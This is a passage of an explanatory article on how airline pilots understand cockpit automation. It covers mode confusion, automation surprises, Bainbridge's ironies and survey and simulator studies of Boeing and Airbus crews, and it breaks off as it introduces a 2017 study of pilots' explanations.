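# How Pilots and Other Operators Understand Automated Systems, and What They Need Explained

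## What must an operator understand about an automated system?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. It seldom removes people entirely. An airliner on autopilot still has two pilots, an automated chemical plant still has staff in its control room, and a car that steers itself on the motorway usually still has a driver who must be ready to take over. In human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, an operator is someone responsible for a system that a machine partly or wholly controls. Airline pilots are the operators researchers have studied most closely, because computers took over much of routine flying in the early 1980s and because aviation keeps unusually good records of what goes wrong.

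Once the controls are automatic, the operator's work becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals for a machine, monitoring its progress and stepping in when needed. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA, described a flight as a set of nested control loops. The innermost loop damps an oscillation that is usually too fast for human reactions, so a device handles it without the crew's attention. The next loop keeps the aircraft pointing the right way from moment to moment, which a pilot can do by hand or leave to the autopilot. The third loop is navigation, which involves occasional turns and climbs, and the loop outside that covers rare decisions such as diverting to another airport. Wiener and Curry expected pilots to keep making these rare decisions, partly because they are complex and partly because of legal liability and social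 pressure.

### One flight, step by step

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a typical computerised cockpit of the period. Before departure, a pilot usually types the route into the control display unit, a small keyboard and screen connected to the flight management system. This onboard computer stores the flight plan and can steer the aircraft along it. A map display draws the route so the crew can check it before relying on it.

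After take-off the pilot uses the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons usually at the top centre of the instrument panel. The pilot presses two of its buttons to select Lateral Navigation and Vertical Navigation, the modes in which the computer follows the stored route and its planned heights and speeds. The autopilot then moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail, and the autothrottle sets the engines' thrust. To confirm which modes are active, the pilot reads the mode annunciations, a line of short text on the main flight display. This line also shows any armed modes, which will become active when their conditions are met. The pilot then watches the aircraft turn and climb.

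An air traffic controller now asks for a heading and an altitude that are not in the plan. The pilot dials both numbers into the mode control panel and selects Heading Select and Level Change, simpler modes that each hold or seek a single dialled value. The aircraft leaves the stored route and flies to the new targets until the pilot returns control to the flight management system. As well as dialling a number, the pilot must make sure that a mode that uses it is active. Sarter and Woods saw pilots in a simulator enter a new target, forget to activate the mode and wonder why nothing happened.

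A mode is a state of the automation that determines what it controls, which target it pursues and how it responds to commands. There are many modes, and Sarter and Woods counted at least five methods of changing altitude alone. This choice lets pilots suit the method to the situation, but they have to know how each method works and which one is running. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, advises pilots to keep a few questions in mind whenever they give the automation a command, including "which mode did I engage and which target did I set" (quoted in AIN, an aviation trade publication, 2020). This work takes little physical effort. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener attributed the load to planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring.

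### Why a mode changes

Pilots can't keep track of modes just by remembering their own actions, because the automation also changes modes without pilot input. Sarter and Woods give three causes of a mode change: the pilot commands it, the aircraft reaches a target (such as a chosen altitude), or the automation acts to protect the aircraft from an unsafe condition. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, a pilot can command a fixed rate of descent. If that rate drives the airspeed out of its target range, the automation switches from vertical speed mode to Level Change, and the rate of descent may change sharply without any action by the crew.

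Causes can also combine. *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology* (Curry, 1985), a field study of the Boeing 767's early service at three airlines, describes an aircraft climbing fast towards a low altitude limit. During the climb the engines hold climb thrust and the pitch of the nose controls the speed. About 1,500 feet below the limit, the autopilot begins to capture the selected altitude, and pitch now controls altitude while the throttles control speed. The pilot, who is also looking outside, misses the change. A moment later the controller clears the aircraft to climb higher, and the pilot dials in the new altitude. The aircraft still levels off at the old altitude, and the throttles come back to hold a speed of about 170 knots that nobody has yet reset. Curry was aboard at least four flights where this happened, and it surprised both pilots each time.

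The equipment worked as its designers had specified. This is common in automation surprises, which are events in which automation does something its operator did not expect.

### Knowing how it works and knowing what it is doing

Two kinds of knowledge would have prevented the surprise. The first is general knowledge that altitude capture starts well below the target altitude and swaps the roles of pitch and thrust. This is part of the pilot's mental model, the beliefs about how a system works that a person uses to explain and predict its behaviour. The second is knowledge of the system's current state, in this case that capture had already begun.

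A mental model is always a simplification. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues describe how this happens. Engineers turn a concept into a "machine model" of the working system. The displays, manuals and training then present an "interface model", which leaves out whatever the designers think the user will not need. The user forms a reduced version of the interface model, which fades with time, lack of practice, fatigue and stress. Calling a pilot's mental model incomplete is therefore not a criticism of the pilot. An omission does harm when two states of the machine look alike to the pilot but respond differently to the same action, because the pilot then cannot predict the result, even if the designer can.

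Mode awareness is an operator's moment-to-moment knowledge of which mode is active, what it implies for the system's behaviour and what will change it. This covers future behaviour as well as present, and Sarter and Woods likewise write of an ability "to track and to anticipate", so reading the annunciation correctly is only part of it. Mode confusion is the corresponding failure, in which the operator either mistakes which mode the automation is in or misunderstands what the mode does. In *What's it doing now?*, a Boeing presentation, Mumaw (2000) drew the problem as the pilot's mental model and the state of the aeroplane joined by an equals sign with a question mark beside it.

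Mode awareness is one part of situation awareness, which also covers the weather, the traffic, the fuel and everything else that matters. Researchers commonly divide situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them together, and anticipating what comes next. Wiener and Curry's example of how much thinking goes into monitoring fits these levels well. A pilot perceives that the destination is 100 miles away, the speed is 200 miles an hour, the engines burn 100 gallons an hour and 40 gallons remain. The pilot then understands that the flight will last another half hour and needs 50 gallons, and anticipates that the aircraft will not reach its destination. A pilot could read every gauge correctly and still miss that last fact. *Situational awareness* can mean either the mental work or its result, and *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*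 separates the two on the grounds that improving the result requires knowing how people arrive at it.

### Wiener's questions

Earl Wiener, who spent much of the 1980s studying airline crews, used to say that the three most common questions on a highly automated flight deck were "What is it doing?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?" These questions have since become a standard test of whether an operator understands a machine, and they recur in research on industrial plants, cars and AI.

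Sources differ on the origin of the three well-known questions. In Curry's 1985 report, a 767 pilot complaining about training asks a similar question about the autopilot, "What is it trying to do?" Many writers date the set of three to Wiener (1989), *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two airlines. Sarter and Woods printed the three questions in August 1993, introducing them as something Wiener "likes to put" that way. They cite the 1989 study elsewhere in the same volume for its survey figures but give no reference for the questions, which suggests that they knew them as something he said. Their 1993 text is the safest early reference for the wording. It also contains a fourth question, "how in the world did we get into that mode?", which Sarter and Woods identify as their own addition. Thirty years later,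 Barshi and colleagues list four questions, including a milder "how did I get here", and credit all of them to a 1989 report by Wiener and Curry.

The fourth question is worth including because the other three concern the present and the future, while a pilot facing an unexpected mode often has to work out what happened in the past few minutes. A display that shows only the current mode gives little help with that.

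### What to teach, what to show and what to explain on request

An explanation, in the broad sense used in human factors, is any information that makes a system's behaviour understandable, whether it comes in training, on a display or in answer to a question. What an explanation can cover depends on when it is given. For example, the 737 can automatically switch out of vertical speed mode. An instructor can teach pilots beforehand that this happens and what triggers it, but a display has to show them that it happened ten seconds ago on the current descent. A pilot who notices the new mode but cannot account for it wants a reason, which might come from the other pilot, a manual or, in principle, the machine.

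Each of these has a weakness. Teaching depends on the pilot recalling, perhaps years later, a fact that has rarely mattered. A continuous display competes for attention with everything else in view, and mode changes tend to cluster in the busiest parts of a flight. Asking takes time and helps only those who have already noticed something odd. Transparency is the degree to which a system shows its state, reasons, expected behaviour and uncertainty during use. It covers what the machine displays continuously and what it provides when asked. Training cannot make a machine more transparent, but it can make a sparse display easier to read.

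The first of Wiener's questions is mainly a matter for displays. "What will it do next?" needs both a display and a mental model, since the answer depends on future events. "Why?" is awkward because it can mean two things. The 767 pilot quoted by Curry wanted to learn the autopilot's purpose and design philosophy in the classroom, before any flying, whereas a pilot whose aircraft has just levelled off at the wrong height wants to know the cause of that particular event. Wiener and Curry raised the second kind of "why" in 1980, when they asked whether an automatic system that is going to change its configuration should do so and then inform the operator or wait for the operator's agreement, and whether it should give its reason. They left these questions open, but their first design guideline was that operators should find the system's operation easy to interpret or understand, so that they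 can detect improper operation and diagnose faults. Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* still recommends the 1980 report's questions to developers and pilots.

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) built such advice into a general design philosophy. Billings, a NASA researcher, did not oppose automation, and accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or fallen during ten years of highly automated two-pilot aircraft. But he worried about a new class of accident, including some in which the automation worked as designed but in a mode incompatible with safe flight. He defined human-centred automation as a tool or resource for the pilot, and set out principles for it and a list of attributes it should have. Predictability, comprehensibility, simplicity and informativeness bear directly on understanding. The others are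 accountability, subordination to the crew, error resistance, error tolerance, adaptability, flexibility and dependability. A designer cannot maximise them all, because the flexibility that pilots value also increases the number of modes.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Even skilled operators find it hard to maintain their understanding of automated systems that mostly work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation, drawing mainly on process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to design them out by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody chose with a human being in mind. In practice, these tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when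 it fails.

Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, but that skill decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Operators are also likely to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

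Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to the thinking that taking over requires. People retrieve knowledge easily when they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Diagnosis also depends on a feel for what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but an operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have that time.

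The remaining task, monitoring, is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. More fundamentally, if engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if a human must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a pace, that the human can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient. Designers of AI systems would later face the same requirement.

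Her last irony is that the most successful automation may require the greatest spending on training. Operators get practice by intervening in the course of their work, and a system that almost never needs intervention gives them none. Written procedures cannot replace this training, because they cannot cover every event and the operator is there to handle the ones they omit.

Bainbridge argued this from existing research on skill, memory and vigilance and ran no new experiment. Some parts of the argument have more support than others. The early cockpit evidence on manual skill was mixed. Training staff told Wiener and Curry that copilots coming off highly automated wide-body jets had lost some of their manual skill, but Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which lost flying proficiency had been cited as a factor. Curry found no loss of skill among the Boeing 767 pilots he studied, but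 they were deliberately flying by hand to prevent it, and his data came only from the aircraft's introductory period. Both reports are consistent with Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should regularly take the controls. However, an hour of hand-flying every week can maintain a pilot's manual skill without giving any practice in the other half of the job, such as working out why the autopilot has just levelled off.

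*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable over three decades, but Bainbridge's ironies remained and new ones had appeared in cloud computing. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to human factors itself, which tends to treat human variability as a fault to control through training, procedures and automation, although few of those remedies would work unless people adapted.

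## What did pilots of the first computerised cockpits misunderstand?

Between February and July 1983, Curry collected questionnaires from 102 Boeing 767 pilots at three airlines. The aircraft was new, and half of the pilots had flown it for 100 hours or less. He also attended their ground schools and watched crews on about 40 flights. About 62% of the pilots agreed that what "the automatics" did or failed to do sometimes took them by surprise, though most of these agreed only slightly.

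The most common complaint, from 25 pilots, was about how the autothrottle and autopilot share control of speed and height. Most pilots were used to an autothrottle that stayed off until somebody switched it on again. On the 767 it usually remained armed, so a pilot who had turned it off at the throttles could re-engage it just by selecting a speed mode. Another nine pilots disliked the behaviour of Flight Level Change, a mode for climbing or descending to a dialled altitude. They expected the aircraft to hold the speed showing in the panel's window when they pressed the button, but the system replaced that number with the aircraft's current speed and held that. Curry thought this confused people because the other numbers on the panel are targets that the pilot chooses.

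In Curry's questionnaire, 20 pilots reported that the aircraft had turned the wrong way or failed to pick up a course. One explained that several pilots had forgotten that the next waypoint must be ahead of the aircraft, or the aircraft will turn back towards it. For most of these reports, Curry could not tell whether the pilot had set the system up wrongly, misunderstood it or encountered a real fault. Another 12 pilots reported that a mode had changed without any command, and he suspected the hardware in most of those cases. The questionnaire is therefore better evidence that the systems surprised pilots than that pilots misunderstood them.

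Automation surprises could be serious. In one incident the automation switched from Flight Level Change to vertical speed mode and the airspeed began to fall. No alert sounded until the aircraft was close to its limits, and even then the pilot could think of several reasons to doubt the airspeed indicator, which was correct. On the flights Curry observed, most discrepancies were minor and the crew corrected them by reprogramming the automation. In at least six cases, however, the new settings had no immediate effect or made matters worse, and the pilot seemed less certain of the situation with each change. Curry recommended training pilots to turn all the automation off and then re-engage it one piece at a time.

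### Did the surprises stop once the aircraft were familiar?

Curry warned that his findings applied only to the aircraft's introductory period. For the three-year study of Boeing 757 crews, Wiener surveyed volunteers in 1986 and again in 1987, so many of his pilots had time to get used to their aircraft. Sarter and Woods later put two of Wiener's statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. They sent out 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward put 15 of Wiener's statements to 757 and 767 pilots at a different large US airline in the autumn of 1998. They sent out 2,909 questionnaires and received 562 usable replies.

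| Study | Pilots | Automation still surprises me | There are modes or features I don't understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 102 on the 767, newly introduced | about 62% agreed (similar wording) | not asked |
| Wiener | 757 pilots with over a year's experience of it | about 55% agreed | about 20% agreed |
| Sarter and Woods | 135 on the 737-300 | 67% agreed | 45% agreed |
| Hutchins and colleagues | 562 on the 757 and 767 | average 3.37 out of 5 | average 2.48 out of 5 |

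The last row shows averages on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement. Hutchins and colleagues published only these averages, which cannot be converted into percentages. Their pilots tended to agree that the automation still surprised them, though slightly less than Wiener's pilots had, and tended to disagree that there were modes they did not understand. But the answers about modes formed two clusters, one agreeing and one disagreeing, as Wiener's had. Hutchins's pilots also had much more experience on the aircraft, with a median of 2,570 hours, compared with 1,100 in Wiener's second survey.

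Sarter and Woods wrote that their ratings basically replicated Wiener's. The ratings for surprise were similar, but the share of pilots who reported modes they did not understand was more than twice as high in their survey. The difference could come from the aircraft, the airline's training or which pilots chose to reply, since only 15% did. Earlier experience of another computerised cockpit seemed to help. Among the 19 pilots known to have it, 11% reported modes they did not understand, compared with 54% of those without it.

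Most of these pilots liked the automation, so a pilot's liking for a system is poor evidence that the pilot understands it. More than 86% of Curry's respondents enjoyed flying the 767 more than older aircraft, and 79% said they used the automatic devices a lot because they found them useful. Wiener's pilots were enthusiastic about flying an advanced aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. Hutchins and colleagues' pilots agreed most with the statement that they used automation mainly because it helped them get the job done. For *Transition to Glass*, Wiener (1999) surveyed pilots three times, from their first day of training to about a year into airline flying, and again found positive attitudes.

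There is some doubt about what the surveys measured. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a later working paper from the project that replicated Wiener's survey, called the stability of the answers over ten years "astonishing". The researchers had since interviewed pilots about to train on the Airbus A320, and those who had never flown an automated airliner voiced the same concerns as those who had. The researchers suggested that pilots share a set of beliefs about automation and draw on it when they answer a questionnaire. To test this, they used the interviews to predict whether the answers to a survey statement would form one cluster or two, and were right for nine of the ten statements they tried. But they already had the survey results, so this was a weaker test than a true forecast.

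The project's accounts also differ on the effect of experience. The original report found that pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and fewer modes they did not understand. A later summary, *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft*, describes the influence of experience on attitudes as slight. Both can be true, because a survey of 562 people is large enough to detect a weak relationship. The working paper recommended watching pilots fly.

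### What the pilots described

Sarter and Woods had also asked their 737-300 pilots to describe particular incidents, which are more informative than ratings. The largest group of problems concerned Vertical Navigation. Thirty-eight reports dealt with how it calculates and flies its profile of heights and speeds, often because the pilot could not picture the path the computer had calculated. Another 28 described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Fifty-four reports described trouble entering data, but many of these problems arose because the fleet was running three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats.

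In one incident, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did so but left 31,000 feet in the flight management system as the cruising altitude. When the aircraft reached the point where the descent should have begun, it stayed level, although the autopilot, the autothrottle and Vertical Navigation were all engaged. By the time the pilots worked out why, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent, and the computer commanded 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. The speed rose to the aircraft's maximum, and the steep descent triggered an alert at air traffic control.

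Pilots could make a similar mistake with speed. When a pilot entered a lower cruising speed on one page of the control display unit, the descent page did not change to match, though the pilot might assume it would. The aircraft then accelerated at the start of the descent. In both cases the pilot had given the computer a correct instruction but misunderstood what it applied to.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

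Incident reports cannot show how many other pilots would have made the same mistake, so Sarter and Woods built a simulated flight around the problems they had collected. Twenty airline pilots volunteered. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300, averaging about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were about to finish their training on it. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a fixed trainer designed to teach the flight management system. An instructor played both the second pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer used a prepared sheet to record what the pilot did and said.

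Some of the test events, or probes, actually happened during the flight, such as a changed clearance or a failed radio signal. Others were questions about what the pilot would do or expected to see. The researchers asked most of these questions in quiet phases of the flight and told the pilots not to hurry.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing the route, building a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. But more than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks, including handling an aborted take-off, leaving the approach mode and explaining the loss of a glideslope signal.

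#### Aborting a take-off at 40 knots

Just before take-off, each pilot had to explain how to abort the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The correct answer depends on the autothrottle's mode. At the start of the take-off roll, the pilot advances the throttle levers by hand and presses a button to engage the autothrottle. The mode display then shows N1, a measure of engine speed, and the autothrottle pushes the levers forward to take-off thrust. At 64 knots the display changes to THR HOLD, for "throttle hold". The autothrottle then stops moving the levers, and the pilot can move them freely.

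At 40 knots the aircraft is still in the earlier mode. If the pilot pulls the levers back and lets go, the autothrottle pushes them forward again, adding thrust while the pilot is trying to stop. The pilot therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle as well.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle. They described pulling the throttles back, selecting reverse thrust and braking, which would have been enough above 64 knots. When the researchers asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised what they had missed. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Of the four who disconnected it without prompting, one believed it was standard procedure and did not know the reason.

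Sarter and Woods concluded that 13 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during take-off, while three knew the sequence but failed to apply it. More facts would help only the 13. In the debriefing, the pilots who had proposed holding the levers back argued that this would have worked. Sarter and Woods doubted that anyone who did not expect the levers to move would think of holding them. Nobody aborted a take-off, so the experiment could not show who was right.

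#### Predicting the annunciations

The pilots also had to say which annunciations they expected during the take-off roll. Five of the 20 named both of the important autothrottle indications, N1 and THR HOLD. Twelve named only one, and three could not predict any. Only one of the 20 predicted the entire sequence of mode indications.

Results were similar for landing. The go-around mode, which a pilot uses to abandon a landing and climb away, becomes available when the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet with the autothrottle armed. Five pilots knew this. Eight knew that it depended on height but could not remember the figure, three linked it to the wrong event, and four had no idea.

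These numbers do not directly measure danger, because a pilot can fly safely without reciting annunciations in advance. But a pilot who does not know which annunciation should come next cannot tell from the display that it is missing.

#### Getting out of the approach mode

In an automatic approach, the aircraft follows two radio beams. The localizer keeps it lined up with the runway, and the glideslope guides it down at the right angle. Once the approach mode has captured both beams, it does not respond to commands in the usual way. Sarter and Woods asked what the pilots would do if a controller suddenly told them to change heading and altitude because of other traffic.

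Three methods would have worked. The pilot could press the go-around buttons on the throttles, retune the navigation radio, or switch off the autopilot and both flight directors, which display steering guidance. Three pilots knew all three methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not.

The wrong answers were sensible guesses. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode. Five thought that selecting a different vertical mode, such as altitude hold, would replace it, and four thought that selecting a different lateral mode, such as Heading Select, would do so. In other phases of flight, selecting a new mode does replace the old one. These pilots had learned that rule but did not know about the exception.

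The problem had already occurred on real flights. In one incident from the survey, a controller told a crew on final descent to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left. The crew tried altitude hold and then Heading Select, but neither would engage, so they turned off all the automatic systems. That worked, but a crew avoiding a collision might not have time for two failed attempts.

#### Losing the glideslope

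At about 3,000 feet on the final descent, Sarter and Woods cut off the glideslope signal. The glideslope indicator and the flight director bars disappeared from the main flight display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate without the signal to guide it. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. The researchers did not time them, so it is unknown how many were slow or by how much. They suggested that removing something from a display is a poor way to signal a fault.

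Once the pilots had noticed the failure, the researchers asked about its consequences. Fifty-four per cent answered correctly for a failure at that height, but only 15% knew that below 1,500 feet the same failure disconnects both autopilots. Perhaps not all 20 pilots answered, since 54% of 20 is not a whole number, but both percentages would fit a group of 13.

#### Mistakes in what they did

Some of the evidence came from what pilots did rather than from their answers to questions. Before starting an automatic approach, the pilot had to dial a lower altitude into the mode control panel, or the aircraft would hold its present height. Three of the six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots engaged the approach mode without doing this, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Five of the trainees also forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target,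 compared with two of the experienced pilots.

Another probe required the pilots to fly outbound along a given bearing from Los Angeles. The flight management system always flies towards a waypoint, so a pilot who wanted it to follow the bearing had to create a waypoint further out. All six trainees and half of the experienced pilots had difficulty with this. A similar misunderstanding had surprised the 767 pilots in 1983, when their aircraft turned back towards waypoints behind them. The experienced pilots rarely needed to create such a waypoint, however, because 13 of the 14 preferred a simpler mode that did the same job through the mode control panel.

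Pilots with such gaps could fly competently every day partly because they understood a few methods well and ordinary flights seldom demanded anything else. On all but three of the tasks, Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the experienced pilots and the trainees, so time on the aircraft had not closed most of the gaps. Many of the pilots had not known the gaps were there. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. If that is common, surveys will underestimate the problem, because pilots cannot report gaps they are unaware of.

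### How far can 20 pilots be trusted?

The sample was only 20 volunteers. Even if they had been randomly selected from all 737-300 pilots, 16 wrong answers out of 20 would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Comparisons between the two groups are even less reliable because one group had only six pilots. The broad finding that many pilots had these gaps is much more reliable than any exact percentage.

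Sarter and Woods also made the probes difficult on purpose by choosing situations that had already caused trouble, so a failure rate of 80% on one of them doesn't measure how often pilots go wrong on an ordinary flight. An early abort with the autothrottle on is rare, and so is an order to break off an approach after the aircraft has captured both beams.

Other features of the experiment could have biased the results in either direction. Answering a question in a quiet moment is easier than handling an emergency, so real performance might be worse. The pilots were also told not to hurry, which removed the time pressure that makes these situations dangerous. But a pilot describing a procedure aloud may leave out a step they would perform from habit. The second pilot was the instructor, so participants had no independent colleague to catch their mistakes. The trainer had realistic controls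 and displays but no motion or outside view, and it did not allow hand-flying below 1,000 feet. The researchers made no recordings because they believed that pilots and their unions would refuse, so nobody could check the observer's scoring later.

Some of these doubts apply less to the work as a whole. The incident reports came from normal airline flights and pointed to many of the same features as the simulator did. Woods and Sarter's review of their research, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), also reports direct evidence of such problems from full-mission simulators, which reproduce a complete flight. Woods and Sarter add that these breakdowns happen only occasionally in airline service and usually have no significant consequences.

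### Was it only Boeing?

Boeing made the 767, 757 and 737-300, but there was an early hint that the confusion did not come from its way of designing a cockpit. Curry had talked to operators of the Airbus A310, another new aircraft at the time, and they described very similar experiences.

The Airbus A320 offered a better test because its automation was more complex and could do more on its own. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Woods and Sarter (1997) collected reports of automation surprises from A320 pilots and asked how they monitored the system. Sarter and Woods (2000), in a paper with the same main title, followed this with a full-mission simulator study and argued that a lack of mode awareness is not simply a pilot problem.

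Their 1998 review drew on both the Boeing and the Airbus research. It found that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just received a command, the pilot's mental model has a gap, and the displays give weak feedback about what the system is doing and will do next. Pilots then tend to discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies past the point where it should have started descending. All three conditions appeared in the 737-300 pilots' reports, and none depends on who built the aircraft.

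The A320 research makes it unlikely that only Boeing aircraft had the problem, but it cannot show which manufacturer's aircraft surprised pilots more often, because it has no count of uneventful flights to compare with the incidents. Woods and Sarter expected a change in design to affect both how likely problems were and what form they took.

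## How do pilots learn how the automation works, and why do gaps persist?

Airline pilots learn the standard procedures for a new aircraft's automation in a transition course of classroom and simulator sessions, and they pick up much of the rest while flying passengers. The experienced 737-300 pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested did little better than the trainees on most tasks, so something must stop ordinary flying from filling the gaps that the course leaves in a pilot's mental model.

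### What the course teaches

In the early and mid-1980s, according to Wiener, 15 to 17% of pilots typically failed training courses for computerised cockpits, compared with less than 1% for conventional aircraft. He blamed much of this on poor planning. In 1986 he attended a 757 ground school where the instructor spent the first session teaching the flight management system's keyboard, including how to create new waypoints, with almost no introduction to the aircraft.

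Airlines had largely fixed the failure rate by the 1990s. For *Transition to Glass*, Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses followed Continental Airlines pilots through their move to the 757 between 1993 and 1997. They surveyed the pilots three times, analysing 147, 102 and 99 questionnaires respectively. Only two of the original volunteers failed, and only about 10% had felt very apprehensive when they arrived. In a 1998 survey, the Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation collected the views of 1,268 pilots of similar aircraft in the Asia-Pacific region. The Flight Safety Foundation reprinted that survey alongside Wiener's study.

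A pilot can pass such a course without understanding the system. Sarter had criticised the courses as "bottom-up" because they taught pilots how to do each task but not the overall design of the flight management system. She argued that pilots who learned the design first could work out the consequences of an unfamiliar mode. Wiener thought there was no simple answer. Airlines had once taught pilots a great deal about equipment that only mechanics could adjust, and had dropped this with good reason when jets arrived. He accepted that knowing how the modes work together was a different matter, but thought only research and experience on the line could show how much of it pilots needed. Some pilots were already buying manuals on cockpit automation that their airlines had not approved and that could contain errors.

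Mumaw, at Boeing, took a firmer view in 2000, saying that transition training concentrated on "how" and needed more "why" and "when". Knowing "how" is being able to set up a mode, knowing "why" is understanding its purpose and what makes it behave as it does, and knowing "when" is being able to choose it over the alternatives. Mumaw thought pilots were learning a limited set of procedures, with no framework for reasoning about anything outside it. The complaint persisted in 2014, when a Flight Safety Foundation guide said that training stressed "button pushing" over accurate mental models (quoted in Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship*, 2020).

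### What pilots work out on the line

In *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, Hutchins (2007) studied what pilots learn after the course by following 15 pilots moving to the Airbus A320. He interviewed them in the first days of training, in their first months of airline flying, and after about a year and about 18 months. Observers rode in the cockpit for about half of the interviews. He counted how often the pilots used each of 22 automation terms and noted which terms they used together.

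The pilots mastered the "selected" modes first, in which the aircraft follows a target the pilot dials in. They took longer to learn the "managed" modes, in which the flight management system supplies the targets from the stored plan. The hardest was the managed descent, in which the computer works backwards from the height and speed limits along the route to find a path the aircraft can fly at the planned speeds with its engines idling. After 18 months the pilots' understanding of this mode was still changing and incomplete. Word counts are an indirect measure of understanding, and only seven pilots gave the last interview, but the order in which they learned the modes is plausible because a pilot can see a dialled target on the panel, while the computer's path depends on several quantities at once.

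In *What Pilots Learn about Autoflight While Flying on the Line*, Hutchins and Holder (2001) found that the pilots reasoned with a few simple models of how the automation controls the aircraft, which their training had not taught them. According to *After 18 months in service*, a slide from Hutchins's research, pilots by then knew when to expect the automation to work well and when to expect trouble, but they still lacked a clear and complete model of it.

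Airline flying is a poor way to learn the rest. Mumaw listed several obstacles: pilots get little feedback on the state of the system, they cannot see its underlying structure, they have no teacher at hand, and the system is complex enough to seem inconsistent. A mode may follow the same rule on two flights but behave differently because the rule includes a condition the pilot doesn't know about.

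### How rare conditions drop out

Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, proposed a mechanism by which pilots lose such conditions. He first wrote down the 44 rules that determine when four of the 737's vertical modes arm, engage and disengage, and he estimated that the whole autopilot had more than 100 or even 200. The airline's operations manual was sometimes incomplete or wrong, so even a conscientious pilot could not have learned all the rules from it alone. Javaux also had to use a maintenance manual, interviews and simulator sessions.

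One of the rules is that the altitude hold button works only if the autopilot is not already following the glideslope. This explains why altitude hold would not engage for the crew in Sarter and Woods's survey whom a controller told to level off on final descent. Pilots use the rule several times on a normal flight, and the condition is almost always met. Javaux argued that pilots therefore remember a shorter version, in which pressing the button always makes the aircraft level off.

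Pilots may forget, or never properly learn, a rule that almost never operates, such as the automatic switch out of vertical speed mode. Forgetting a whole rule is a different process from losing one condition of a familiar rule.

Javaux's second mechanism is generalisation. Several of the 737's vertical modes end when the autopilot captures the selected altitude, so pilots can save effort by learning one rule for all of them. The go-around mode appears to follow the same rule. But with both autopilots engaged, it gives way to altitude capture only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the trim of the tail is suitable for a single autopilot. Both conditions are usually met and go-arounds are rare, so pilots seldom see the exception. If either condition fails, the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude, and a pilot relying on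 the general rule may not be watching for it.

This account explains why extra flying hours might not help. The simplified rule predicts the right outcome on nearly all routine flights, so flying more keeps confirming it. Javaux acknowledged that his evidence was preliminary. He took his frequencies from instructors' estimates rather than flight records, and he already knew which gaps Sarter and Woods had found. But he also predicted some difficulties that nobody had reported to him, and instructors at Sabena, the Belgian airline where he worked, confirmed them.

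### Explaining five surprises

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe (2017) later tested pilots' understanding directly. For *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, they gave airline pilots short descriptions of events in which working automation had done something unexpected, and asked what could have caused each one. Of the 202 pilots' questionnaires they received, they discarded 24 as unclear or incomplete. The remaining 178 came from 97 captains and 81 first officers with 205 to 20,500 flying hours.

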